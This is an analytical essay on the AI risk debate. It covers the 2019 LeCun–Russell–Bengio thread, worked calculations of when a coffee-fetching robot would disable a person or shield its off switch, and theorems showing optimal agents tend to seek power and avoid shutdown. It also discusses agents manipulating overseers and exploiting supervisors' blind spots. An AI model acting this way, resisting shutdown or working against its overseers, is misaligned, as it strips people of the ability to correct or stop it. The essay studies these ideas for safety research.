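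Russell's best reply is that some present harms are examples of the problem he describes. In *Human Compatible* he discusses social media software designed to maximise clicks by choosing what people see. It can get more clicks by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict than by just showing them what they like, and he thinks that people with extreme views are more predictable. If he is right, somebody studying badly specified objectives is working on both a current harm and a future one. He weakens the example by listing among the consequences the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO, which had plenty of other causes of trouble.

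This reply does not address everything on Etzioni's list. People can tell, without a theory of superintelligence, that a credit-scoring program treats some groups unfairly. Work on one problem may also take money or attention from the other, though nobody in the debate measured whether it did.

### Etzioni's canaries

In his 2020 *MIT Technology Review* article, "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization", Etzioni tried to get beyond competing intuitions by asking what would alert us that superintelligence was near. He ruled out victories at games, because people had framed the problem and designed the solution. He also ruled out the full Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, because a machine that passed it would already have reached human level. He proposed four earlier signs instead.

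The first canary was a program that formulates its own learning problems. A teenager who wants independence, for example, decides to learn to drive, notices that parallel parking needs work, and practises it. Etzioni wrote that machines did nothing of the kind. He told Stanford HAI that the program would have to choose what to learn, label the data and write its own loss function (the measure of error that training reduces). As of the end of 2026, AI agents do a growing share of the research at the leading AI companies, including work of this sort, but people still usually decide what the research is for. Etzioni's warning sign has therefore appeared if the test is technical skill, but not if the machine must also supply its own motive, as the teenager does.

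The second sign was self-driving cars, though Etzioni would count only driving at a human level. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but only in limited areas, while a person with a licence can drive almost anywhere. The third was an AI doctor that could interview patients, consider complications, consult colleagues and cope with the unexpected. Chatbots can now take a patient's history and suggest a diagnosis, but human doctors still examine patients and are responsible for their treatment. Both signs have appeared in part. They also depend on what regulators, insurers and the public allow, so they could lag well behind what machines can do.

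Etzioni's last canary was a limited Turing test, which AI has plainly passed. He had told Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what he should do. Alexa replied that it didn't know that one. He wrote that a program that could hold a substantive dialogue on a rich topic would be a warning. Less than three years later, ChatGPT could do so. In October 2020 Etzioni said that if asked to run a proper Turing test, he would begin by giving the machine the SAT, the American college entrance exam. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4 had scored 1410 out of 1600.

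There were already signs of progress when the article came out. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a critic's post, reprints the article with objections. A commenter there pointed out that GPT-2, a 2019 model, had raised the best score for language models on puzzles like the one about the trophy from 63 to 71 percent, compared with about 92 percent for people.

Etzioni chose his canaries by judgment. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposed a more systematic method of collecting milestones from experts and then mapping which ones lead to others. This might have raised doubts about using self-driving cars as a canary, because language models turned out not to need them.

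The article's weakest claim is that once a canary collapsed there would be "ample time" to design robust off-switches and decide what AI must never do. Etzioni gave no reason to think so, and he had introduced the canaries as signs of breakthroughs on the horizon. *Response to Oren Etzioni* compared his advice to waiting for a local epidemic before funding disease control, an example prompted by the spread of COVID-19 at the time. Russell had already objected to relying on off-switches, writing in 2019 that a superintelligent machine would have thought of them and that we could no more "just switch it off" than beat the Go program AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares.

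Etzioni also accused Bostrom of treating very unlikely disasters as though they were inevitable, like Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of hell is a reason to act as if God exists. The trouble with such reasoning is that one can just as easily imagine a god who punishes Christians. The critic answered that people buckle their seatbelts and insure their houses against events much less likely than human-level AI arriving soon. That answer is right if the chance is a few percent, as many researchers think. But Russell had left himself open to the charge in 2014, when he wrote that concern required only "a more-than-infinitesimal possibility" of catastrophe. One chance in a billion is more than infinitesimal, and at odds that low, Etzioni's objection has some force.

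### How far off does it look now?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts several times in 2026. One of its milestones is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this from late 2029 to mid 2028. A later update shortened the group's forecasts slightly, and the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 made a much larger change. All its authors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately and greatly slowed development. They put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

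These forecasts come from a few people who have long taken short timelines seriously, and their main new evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company. The forecasts may be wrong by years, but they are much earlier than Russell and his opponents expected. Russell's answer to Etzioni's 2016 survey meant a date after March 2041. If the AI Futures Project is roughly correct, he was as mistaken about the date as most of his opponents.

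He was more careful in 2019, when he wrote that success was "quite unlikely" in the next few years and still required several breakthroughs. LeCun's remark that year that there was no visible path to autonomous machines looks weaker now that companies use AI agents for long pieces of work with little supervision. Ng's guess of hundreds of years looks the worst, though only the arrival of such a machine could refute it. Russell's argument about preparation has held up because it never relied on his own predicted date. People who began work in 2014 had a dozen years before the forecasts shortened this far. Under Etzioni's plan, they would have waited for a warning sign, and the clearest one came around the end of 2022. That would have left them about five years before the date the AI Futures Project now gives, which is plenty only if the problem is easy.

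### Did the early work help?

Short timelines mean that waiting would have been harmful if there was useful work to do, but they don't show that there was any. LeCun could accept every date in the November forecast and still argue that the theorists of 2014 wasted their time because they were reasoning about machines unlike the ones that were later built.

Omohundro and Bostrom wrote about agents that pursue explicit final goals. The systems that led to the new forecasts began as programs trained to predict the next word, and they had no utility function that spelled out their goals. Russell's proposal, a machine that is uncertain about what people want and so defers to them, has influenced research, but the leading companies have not rebuilt their systems around it.

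The early theory did give researchers a list of things to look for. It predicted that a capable system might resist being switched off, so they knew to test for this once they had systems that could act, and they have since done so. Otherwise they might have come across the behaviour by accident or mistaken it for an ordinary bug. This benefit is real but modest, and a few good papers might have been enough to secure it.

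A better case for starting early comes from work on learning what people want. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them concerned with safety, showed that they could train a system by repeatedly asking people which of two examples of its behaviour they preferred. A later version of this method helped turn language models into usable assistants. The method did not solve Russell's problem, and it made AI more commercially attractive, which probably shortened the time left to solve it. But it was useful work on objectives, done years before anyone knew what the most capable systems would look like. It also had a forerunner that was not about superintelligence, a 2000 paper by Russell and Andrew Ng on how a machine could infer a person's goals by watching what the person does.

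## What did LeCun, Zador, Russell and Bengio say to one another in 2019?

LeCun and Russell disagreed through journalists for several years before they argued with each other directly. Del Prado interviewed LeCun by email for *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future* while LeCun was running Facebook's AI research. LeCun said AI systems would most likely have emotions, but had no reason to have jealousy or an instinct for self-preservation. Destructive emotions would appear only if people built them in, and he didn't see why anyone would want to. He traced emotions to instinctive drives and the anticipation of rewards. The second source is a problem for his argument, because a machine that anticipates a reward and can foresee someone switching it off first already has something like a reason for fear.

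LeCun told the BBC much the same, and Russell attacked that view in *Vanity Fair* in 2017 with his example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. He ended with a jab: "People have explained this to LeCun in very simple terms." Two years later LeCun pasted the passage into the Facebook thread and complained that Russell had called him stupid. The word isn't in the passage, but it is easy to see why LeCun took it that way.

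In February 2016, LeCun posted on Facebook that a robot takeover would require a series of stupid engineering mistakes, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine and no brakes. Muehlhauser (2016), the former head of MIRI, answered in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* that he knew of nobody who was worried about a malevolent machine. He wrote that the concern was about "convergent instrumental goals" that harm people incidentally. He then quoted Russell's point that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those variables. For example, a taxi program told only to minimise journey time would sacrifice any amount of fuel and passenger comfort to save a second.

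That is a good argument, but it differs from the one about the coffee. The taxi program does damage because its objective leaves something out, whether or not the program has any reason to keep itself running. Muehlhauser's post gave the name of one argument and the explanation of another, and the participants in the 2019 thread conflated the two in the same way.

### Elephants, orangutans and testosterone

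In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American on 26 September 2019, LeCun and Zador argued that intelligence does not bring with it a drive to dominate. They said people confuse the two because our ancestors were often violent primates who used intelligence to gain rank. In their view, intelligence is an adaptation like horns or sharp claws, and having horns does not make an animal want to dominate others. They argued that this confusion leads people to believe the science fiction plot in which a sufficiently intelligent computer, such as HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* or Skynet in *The Terminator*, does whatever it must to survive.

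LeCun and Zador argued that animals have survival instincts because natural selection hardwired them into even the simplest nervous systems. AI systems never went through natural selection, they argued, so they had no need to evolve one. They concluded that an AI system's intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it.

LeCun and Zador used two other intelligent species to argue that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males live in looser groups and often fight, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the females do not seek dominance, though males sometimes fight over them. LeCun and Zador added that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

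The animals are reasonable evidence that intelligence does not bring a taste for rank. They tell us little about self-preservation, since a female elephant with no interest in rank will still defend herself against a lion. The bull elephants are an awkward example, too. If they fight because only the strongest can mate, then fighting is a means to something else, which is the kind of behaviour that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted for machines. (Evolution gave elephants the habit, of course, whereas a machine would have to work it out.)

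Bostrom would have agreed with the article's main claim. In the paper that named instrumental convergence, he also argued that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He then argued that machines with different goals would still find the same means useful, which LeCun and Zador did not discuss. Their own definition of intelligence, the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, points towards this second argument. A machine that is good at this, and that knows people can switch it off, would presumably use that knowledge to pursue its goal too.

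Zador and LeCun ended the article with dangers they took more seriously, including autonomous weapons, lost jobs and greater inequality. In their worst case, armies of superintelligent robots fight a third world war but "remain under our command". Their only reason for expecting the robots to obey was that AI lacks a survival instinct.

### From instincts to safeguards

LeCun posted a link to the article on Facebook, and the argument took place in the comments. Ben Pace, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, copied the thread there as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, after tidying the formatting and fixing some typos. The French site Parlons Futur published a partial copy, *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio*. The two copies agree closely on what the main participants wrote, but the French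 one omits Rossi, so it includes an answer from Russell without the question that prompted it.

Parlons Futur preserves a side discussion that Pace left out. In it, LeCun argued that physics limits intelligence. He said a computer of a given size can get rid of only so much heat, and its signals cannot travel faster than light, so a smarter machine has to be larger and use more power, which makes it easier to attack. A commenter named Emilio Frangella objected that we cannot predict the behaviour of something vastly more intelligent than all of humanity. LeCun replied that a virus cannot predict our behaviour either but can still kill us.

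The main argument began when another commenter, Elliot Olds, raised a step missing from the article. He told LeCun that an AI instructed to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown, because shutdown would interfere with making money, unless its designers specifically prevented this. Olds said he had never seen LeCun address the point directly. Russell joined in with a toy MDP in which a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, and which has no emotions or survival instinct, does best by disabling the person who might switch it off. He added that the point "cannot be addressed because it's a simple mathematical observation". Bengio then asked LeCun for his response.

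LeCun stated the argument accurately and made five objections. The first was that the robot's self-preservation instinct disappears once it has delivered the coffee. The others concerned safeguards and ways of stopping a machine that had gone wrong. He insisted that he understood instrumental convergence but thought it relevant only in "a fantasy world", where people smart enough to design superintelligent machines were stupid enough to give them moronic objectives with no safeguards.

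This position differed from the article's. If the robot's self-preservation instinct disappears when the coffee arrives, then the robot had one until then, although nobody built it in and the robot never evolved. LeCun had more or less granted the usefulness claim, and even the pursuit claim for a machine without safeguards, and was now denying the catastrophe claim. His new position was much easier to defend, but it depended on what engineers would do, and the example of elephants no longer supported it.

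A few comments later, LeCun again appealed to animal behavior. He wrote that instrumental subgoals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives", since otherwise non-social animals such as orangutans would show more domination. The orangutan example doesn't establish this. An animal that lives alone and eats mostly fruit has little to gain from ruling others of its species, so dominance may be a poor means to its ends. In general, a means matters as much as the end that depends on it. People have no instinct to undergo chemotherapy, but they put up with it because they want to live.

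LeCun's own argument also relied on instrumental subgoals. He wrote that laws keep people in line by creating subgoals such as "don't steal", which people adopt to avoid punishment. If such subgoals were generally weak, laws would not work very well. His partial answer was that machines will be easier to control than people because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, without relying on punishment.

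Meanwhile the tone was getting worse. Zador doubted that killing people would be the robot's best plan, and Russell answered sarcastically that Zador had changed the example. Russell then wrote that the behaviours he feared had nothing to do with built-in emotions, so arguing against building them in was "completely missing the point". LeCun replied that it missed the point to argue that emotions of survival "will inevitably lead to dangerous behavior". But Russell had said that the danger did not require such emotions, so LeCun was rebutting a claim Russell had not made.

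Rossi asked why anyone would build a machine that was not aligned with human values. She agreed that a coffee robot needs guidelines that rank a human life above coffee, and said that value alignment was not an easy research challenge. Richard Mallah, of the Future of Life Institute, objected that there are too many such caveats to write each one into an objective, and that people have strong incentives to sell AI before it is safe enough.

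Russell replied to Rossi, "That's what we are doing, all the time." One of his examples was Google's photo software, which in 2015 had labelled Jacky Alciné, a Black programmer, and a friend as gorillas. Software trained to minimise its total number of errors treats that mistake as no worse than confusing two breeds of dog. Russell said there was "no hope" of working out the right objective in advance and then installing it in a machine. Rossi remained more optimistic and thought that combining symbolic reasoning with machine learning could bring the problem closer to a solution.

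### Bengio's summary

Bengio then summarized the two sides as he understood them. His summary has shaped how people remember the debate, so it is worth comparing with the original comments.

| Bengio's account | What they had written |
|---|---|
| LeCun and Zador think it would be stupid to give AI explicit instincts for dominance. | They had argued that AI lacks such instincts. LeCun reserved "stupid" for people who leave out safeguards. |
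| Russell replies that dangerous behaviour may arise anyway, from imperfect objectives and intermediate goals. | Russell had put it more strongly. In his example, the robot would "necessarily" disable the person. |
| LeCun and Zador reply that it would be stupid not to program "laws of robotics". | Their article cited Isaac Asimov's fictional law against harming humans. In the thread LeCun proposed safeguard terms in the objective, and a way to add more later. |
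| Russell fears that a gap will always remain, which a powerful system could exploit as corporations act legally but immorally. | Russell had said that nobody could work out the right objective in advance. The comparison with legal but immoral conduct was Bengio's own. |
| LeCun and Zador would build military robots to kill rogue AI. | LeCun objected that he meant something like police, with jurisdiction over AI systems only. |

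The summary is mostly fair, and Zador said he agreed with much of it. He also accepted that value alignment is important and unsolved. Bengio said he was guessing at Russell's objection to defensive robots, which Russell had called "frankly terrifying" before suggesting that the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve.

Its main fault is omitting each side's best idea. LeCun had said that designers could correct an objective after discovering a mistake, so his argument didn't require them to get it right the first time. Russell wanted people to stop building machines that treat their objective as fixed and known. Without these ideas, the dispute looks like one over whether to trust programmers to write good rules.

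Bengio suggested that the real difference might be how cautious they were. Perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of fixing the alignment problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. A one in a thousand chance of killing eight billion people means an average of eight million deaths, so this would be a serious disagreement even if everybody accepted the same odds. But nobody else in the thread had given a figure. LeCun later said that they disagreed about the size of the risk, and he does not seem to have thought he was tolerating a danger that Russell would not.

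Bengio also worried that even if engineers learn to prevent accidents, a greedy or foolish person might release a dangerous system on purpose, and it wouldn't have to be superintelligent. He thought this was a reason to keep any person, company or machine from gaining too much power. Even if AI lacks a survival instinct, as LeCun and Zador argued, this danger remains, because the bad motive would be a human's.

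### Must someone design an existential threat?

LeCun replied that humanity has dealt with misaligned values for thousands of years, by teaching children how to behave and using laws to restrain adults, corporations and governments. He expected mistakes with AI, as there had been with early jetliners that lost their wings. But he wrote that "existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such," and he did not think there was a high risk of building one by accident.

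This is his weakest point in the thread, and he had already contradicted it. Shortly before, he had written that society's control of corporations and governments occasionally fails, and that this was a more immediate existential threat than AI. Nobody designs a government to fail. He may have been thinking of nuclear weapons, which people did design to be destructive, but he didn't say so.

Russell answered with the example of climate change. He argued that people created the corporation to make a profit, without intending to endanger humanity. Yet fossil fuel companies had foreseen global warming five decades earlier, planned for it, and run a campaign that "outwitted the rest of the human race". In his view, they won in the real world despite losing the academic argument. He had just come from a meeting of the National Academy of Sciences on technologies for controlling the climate, such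 as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. He said the consensus there was that these technologies were too dangerous to develop, because the companies would use them as an excuse to keep burning carbon.

Russell connected this to what economists call externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. He used the idea for harms to things the objective does not mention, like the passenger's comfort in the taxi. A government can measure pollution and tax it, but it is much harder to put a price on software that manipulates what people want. Russell therefore proposed that machines should avoid disturbing anything whose value is unclear to them.

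The fossil fuel example shows that enormous harm can happen without anyone intending it, but it is an imperfect counterexample. Russell wrote only that many people consider climate change "existential or near-existential". The companies also had billions of willing customers, so their pursuit of profit is only part of the explanation. CFCs would have been a clearer example. Chemists introduced them as refrigerants around 1930 because they were not toxic or flammable, and decades later other chemists discovered that they were destroying the ozone layer. But in 1987 governments agreed to cut CFC production, and the ozone layer is now recovering. LeCun expected mistakes with AI to turn out roughly the same way.

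### LeCun's four points of agreement

LeCun did not reply about climate change in either copy. Near the end he proposed four things on which he and Russell perhaps agreed, numbering them from zero:

0. Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives.
1. Objectives must therefore be updatable.
2. People must update them to correct bad effects whenever these emerge.
3. There should be an easy way to train minor aspects of an objective through simple interaction, as we educate children.

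He thought they might disagree only about the risk of inadvertently producing a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a badly designed and "(somehow) un-modifiable" objective. This was a retreat from his claim that such threats have to be designed, since he now treated an accidental threat as a question of how likely it was.

Russell did not respond to the list in either copy, so it remained an offer. He would surely have accepted the first item, which is close to his complaint about the standard model. He might have objected to the idea that updating the objective is enough, since he had pointed out earlier in the thread that a company which resets a bad objective is presumably still optimising a fixed one.

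The word "somehow" obscures a large problem. If Omohundro and Bostrom were right that a machine has a reason to protect its objective from changes, nobody would have to make the objective un-modifiable, because a capable enough machine would try to prevent changes itself. Russell concentrated on the off switch and never made this argument, although it applies directly to the safeguard LeCun relied on most.

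Bengio agreed with LeCun that we have much more control over machines than over people, but thought that a future system might be intelligent enough to foil our attempts to set its objective. LeCun replied that we could then build equally powerful systems to set the objective for us. He compared these to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one neural network produces outputs such as images and a second, the discriminator, judges whether they look real.

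Bengio, a co-author of the 2014 paper that introduced these networks, was not reassured. He said that discriminators tend to be biased, and that if the discriminator stays fixed while the other network trains against it, training goes wrong because that network keeps producing a single kind of output that the discriminator accepts. An AI system might similarly learn to exploit the blind spots of the system that supervises it. Bengio did not think the problem was hopeless, but he wanted more research. He said he liked Russell's approach of making a machine uncertain about the consequences of its actions, so that it avoids those that might hurt people.

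Bengio's comment also comes last in both copies. He accepted LeCun's point that societies correct their mistakes, but worried about what happens as companies, governments and perhaps AI systems become more powerful. He argued that when the agents were "just weak humans", a bad law or a badly chosen objective did only limited, local damage. A smarter agent can exploit the flaw more easily, and a more powerful one can do more harm with it, possibly to the whole of society, which leaves less time to react. This is the best reply to LeCun in the thread, because LeCun's second point was that people should correct bad effects when they emerge, and that works only if the first bad effects are mild enough that someone can still correct them.

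### Turner's criticism

Alex Turner spent the summer of 2019 in Berkeley trying to prove mathematically that instrumental convergence exists, and was frustrated that the debate began before he had finished. In a later review, he called the debate "really, really confused" and said he would never use it to introduce anyone to the subject.

Turner began with the claim under the article's headline that AI never needed to evolve, "so it didn't develop the survival instinct". He pointed out that even if evolution produces survival instincts, it doesn't follow that nothing else does. Logicians call this mistake denying the antecedent, though Turner used the name of a different fallacy. The article also lists flight as a product of evolution, but aeroplanes fly without having evolved. LeCun had told Del Prado that AI is to the brain as aeroplanes are to birds.

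LeCun and Zador can defend the body of their article better than the line above it. In the body, they correctly wrote that AI systems "did not need to evolve a survival instinct". If evolution is the only known source of such instincts, it is reasonable to ask anyone who expects them in machines to name another source. That defence stopped working once Olds and Russell named one.

Turner's larger complaint was that both sides were arguing about the wrong thing. He thought they should have agreed on a description of the environment, stated what objectives a machine might have, and then debated how likely it was that seeking power would be optimal, or that a machine would learn to do it. Russell's single example shows that a machine can have a reason to disable people, but not how often machines would have one. Turner was a little hard on Zador, who did make a claim about probability when he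 said that killing all humans would be optimal in almost no scenarios, though he offered no way to calculate it.

Turner's question would not have settled the matter, because the answer depends on which objectives designers choose. Suppose a robot might have any of ten objectives, nine of which are easier to achieve if it stays on. If all ten are equally likely, there is a 90 percent chance that the robot has a reason to stay on. If designers pick the tenth objective 99 times out of 100, the chance is 1 percent. Turner acknowledged LeCun and Zador's good point that people choose a machine's objective and need not choose one that rewards seeking power.

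He has since added a warning to his own review. In the review, he treated a reward function as specifying what a machine wants, which he now considers a serious misconception because rewards in training shape a system's behaviour without necessarily becoming its goal. That brings him closer to LeCun's statement in the thread that the AI systems of 2019 carried out their tasks with no regard to the objective used to train them.

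## Does the coffee robot argument go through?

Russell described his coffee robot to LeCun in two sentences, without numbers. The robot's only reward comes from fetching the coffee, a person may switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Russell said the robot would press the button even if the chance of shutdown was tiny. The calculation mostly supports this claim, but he left out a condition.

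### The price of pressing the button

Suppose the coffee is one step away and reaching it earns a reward of 1. MDPs usually include a discount, which makes later rewards worth less, and here each step multiplies the reward's value by 0.99. Let *p* be the chance that the person switches the robot off before it reaches the coffee. If the robot goes straight there, its expected reward is 0.99 × (1 − *p*). If it disables the person first, it takes an extra step, but then nothing can stop it, so its expected reward is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 whatever *p* is.

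| Chance of shutdown | Go straight for the coffee | Disable the person first |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9405 | 0.9801 |
| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.9801 |
| 0.5% | 0.9851 | 0.9801 |

Disabling the person causes a delay that reduces the coffee's value by 1 percent. It is therefore the better plan if it removes a 5 percent risk of failure, but the worse one if the risk is only 0.5 percent.

In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell said "however small", which is true only if pressing the button has no downside for the robot. He mentioned no discount or delay, so a charitable reader can assume there were none, in which case the robot presses the button for any *p* above zero. But outside a toy model, few actions have no downside. Russell was more plainly wrong in *Vanity Fair* when he said that "any risk to the coffee has to be countered", because a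 robot that stopped to counter every risk would often deliver the coffee cold.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) describes a more general result by Elliott Thornley. Thornley's agent can leave its off button alone, press it, or try to stop anyone from pressing it. He proved that if the agent prefers what it expects to happen when it stays on, it will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing the button. In his model this takes no longer than leaving the button alone, and he assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button. Tampering therefore has no downside for the agent, and under these assumptions Russell's "however small" holds.

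### Retaliation and force fields

Zador asked who had decided that disabling the person was the best plan. He argued that unless the robot was all-powerful, it would have to account for people fighting back, perhaps with their own armed robots.

To add Zador's objection to the model, let *q* be the chance that the attack fails and people destroy the robot. Attacking is then worth 0.9801 × (1 − *q*). With a 5 percent chance of shutdown, attacking remains the better plan until *q* passes about 4 percent. A robot that attacked someone in a busy office would surely run a bigger risk than that, so Zador is right about robots in ordinary circumstances.

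However, the threshold rises with the chance of shutdown. Suppose the person is walking over to switch the robot off, so that the chance is 95 percent. Carrying on towards the coffee is now worth about 0.05, while attacking is worth 0.098 even if it fails nine times out of ten. The robot can lose only the coffee, which it will probably lose anyway. The threat of retaliation therefore gives much less protection to someone who has decided to stop the robot than to people who would probably have left it running.

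Zador also objected that an all-powerful robot would have endless ways to protect itself without killing anyone, such as putting an impenetrable force field around the off switch. He compared the killer robot to someone who is asked for two numbers that add up to 4 and gives the correct but unnatural answer of 642 and −638.

Suppose the robot can also shield the switch, and that this takes one step, always works and provokes nobody. Shielding is then worth 0.9801. If attacking the person carries even a 2 percent risk of retaliation, attacking is worth only 0.9605, so the robot's best plan is to shield the switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can ever switch off "is also one of the things we are trying to avoid". That is a good answer, because Zador's peaceful robot still has the motive that LeCun had said machines would lack. But Zador's example counts against what Russell told *Vanity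 Fair*, that a robot whose coffee you threaten is "going to kill you", because having a reason to stay on doesn't determine the method it uses.

Clark (2026) develops this point in *The Veto Variable*, arguing that an agent with a settled goal has a reason to make people less likely to overrule it. It might do so by removing them, complying, making itself indispensable or influencing what they want, depending on the drawbacks of each. A machine that sincerely valued human welfare would have no reason to kill people, but it might still manage them so that they never tried to switch it off. Russell's example, with its single button, makes these quieter options easy to miss, though they seem more likely in practice than an attack.

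### Once the coffee arrives

LeCun's first reply was that the robot's motive ends with its task. Once it has delivered the coffee, you can turn it off.

In the model this is correct. After delivery the robot can earn no more reward, so it loses nothing by being shut down and has no reason to use a step preventing it. But people often want to stop a machine because of how it is doing its task. If the robot is about to run over the cat on its way to the kitchen, someone needs to switch it off before it delivers the coffee.

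The reply also depends on the task having an end. Suppose the robot must instead bring a coffee at every step for as long as it runs, and the person has a 0.5 percent chance of switching it off at each step. A robot that leaves the person alone can expect about 66 cups after discounting (0.98505 + 0.98505² + …). A robot that disables the person first misses one cup but can then expect about 98. Disabling the person is the better choice whenever the chance of shutdown is above roughly one in ten thousand per step. For the single errand, the threshold was one in a hundred, so a 0.5 percent chance was too small to matter.

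Many of the jobs people want machines to do are more like the standing order. Olds's example in the thread was an AI that makes as much money as possible on the stock market, a task that is never finished. LeCun accepted that open-ended objectives were different, and said that only a fool would give one to a powerful machine without safeguards. So his point about the coffee works best as advice to give machines short tasks with a clear end, and it does not refute Russell's argument about machines given longer ones.

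### One goal in four

Russell had said that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to stay on. Turner had complained that nobody in the 2019 debate asked how often this would be true, and he and his colleagues worked out a way to study the question. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) examines whether people worry about power-seeking machines only because they imagine them as human, and cites LeCun and Zador's article and the Facebook thread in connection with that suspicion.

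They describe the environment, leave the rewards blank, and ask how many ways of filling them in would make a given action optimal. Suppose a robot can end up permanently in the kitchen, in the lobby, at its charging station or switched off, and that it cares only about where it ends up. If the rewards for these four outcomes are drawn at random, independently and from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is therefore best for one reward function in four, and the other three give the robot a reason to avoid it. With a hundred possible outcomes, shutdown would be best for only one in a hundred.

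The general proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes shutdown the best ending, exchanging the rewards for shutdown and the kitchen produces a function that makes the kitchen best. Every function that favours shutdown therefore has a counterpart that favours avoiding it, or several counterparts if there are several other endings. Turner and colleagues used this idea to prove that an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will tend to avoid any one state that it can't leave. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who walks into a ghost stays in the "game over" state, while a player who survives can reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

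They define power as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over the goals it might have. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two random draws. But more power is not always worth having. In one of their examples, one path leads to three endings and has a power of 3/4, while another leads to only two of those endings and has a power of 2/3. The second path is the better choice for the two thirds of reward functions that favor one of its endings, because it reaches them sooner.

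These results support Russell's generalisation if we weaken "any goal" to "most goals", and they define "most". They give much weaker support to his prediction of violence. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but wrote that they did not yet formally understand when an agent that seeks power will disempower anyone else.

### Optimal policies and trained machines

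The theorems concern optimal policies in a world with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. They represent shutdown as a single state with no way out, and the main result about shutdown ignores discounting. Turner and colleagues warned that real tasks rarely fit this description, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that they had not proved that superintelligent machines would seek power.

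In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) went further, writing that because most possible goals conflict with ours, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". That would follow if training picked goals more or less at random, but his theorems do not show that it does.

An optimal policy can also be a poor guide to what training produces. Engineers might train a coffee robot in an office where nobody touches its off switch, then move it to one where people do. The optimal policy in the new office may be to guard the switch. But the trained robot has never been shut down, so it may not have learned how to prevent it, and may keep working until someone turns it off. It may not even have learned to value coffee. If the coffee machine was always next to a window during training, the robot may have learned to go to windows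 instead.

Turner and Tadepalli tried to narrow this gap in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They acknowledged that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal, and extended the results to many other ways of making decisions. The extension requires, roughly, that someone could point the same process at a different target, as engineers could train the coffee robot to fetch tea instead. Most useful training methods meet this requirement. But the result is still based on counting the targets a method could have, and engineers need to know which target their own training will produce.

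Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár addressed that problem in 2023 by considering only the goals that fit a machine's training and assuming that the machine is equally likely to learn any of them. Training doesn't settle the rewards in unfamiliar situations, so they could repeat the swapping argument there and conclude that the machine would probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects to the assumption. A person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will also leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one, because they have learned something about stealing. The assumption implies that a machine would learn nothing about the albino snake from its training.

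He is right that modern systems generalise much better than this. But a system could still learn something its designers didn't intend and apply it well in new situations. Whether that happens depends on how training works, and we can't find out by counting reward functions.

### When does power-seeking predict anything?

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asked what we can predict about an agent if we know only that it has goals and pursues them rationally. He imagined an agent with random goals, so that every outcome is equally likely to be a favourite. He measured its power by the range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes, that it can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose the first.

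Survival usually fits this description, because a living agent can do nothing, as a dead one must, or do something else. Tarsney admits that this requires "a modicum of idealization". For example, if the office would replace a broken coffee robot with a better one, the robot's destruction leads to an outcome that it can't produce by standing still. Still, this is a cleaner argument than the toy MDP for Russell's remark about being unable to fetch the coffee when dead. It doesn't depend on a particular button, or even on the agent wanting coffee.

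But most choices involve a trade-off. A robot that disables a person gains safety but loses the step it takes to do so and any help the person might have given, so its new position doesn't offer everything the old one did. Tarsney proved that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what an agent with random goals will probably choose.

His proof uses a choice between two options for changing the probabilities of four outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that likes three of the outcomes and hates the fourth should take the first option and rule out the fourth, because it is then certain to get an outcome it likes, while the second option would give it a 5/6 chance. An agent that likes only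 one outcome should take the second option, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Neither option gives more power in a sense that would let us predict the choice without knowing how many outcomes the agent likes.

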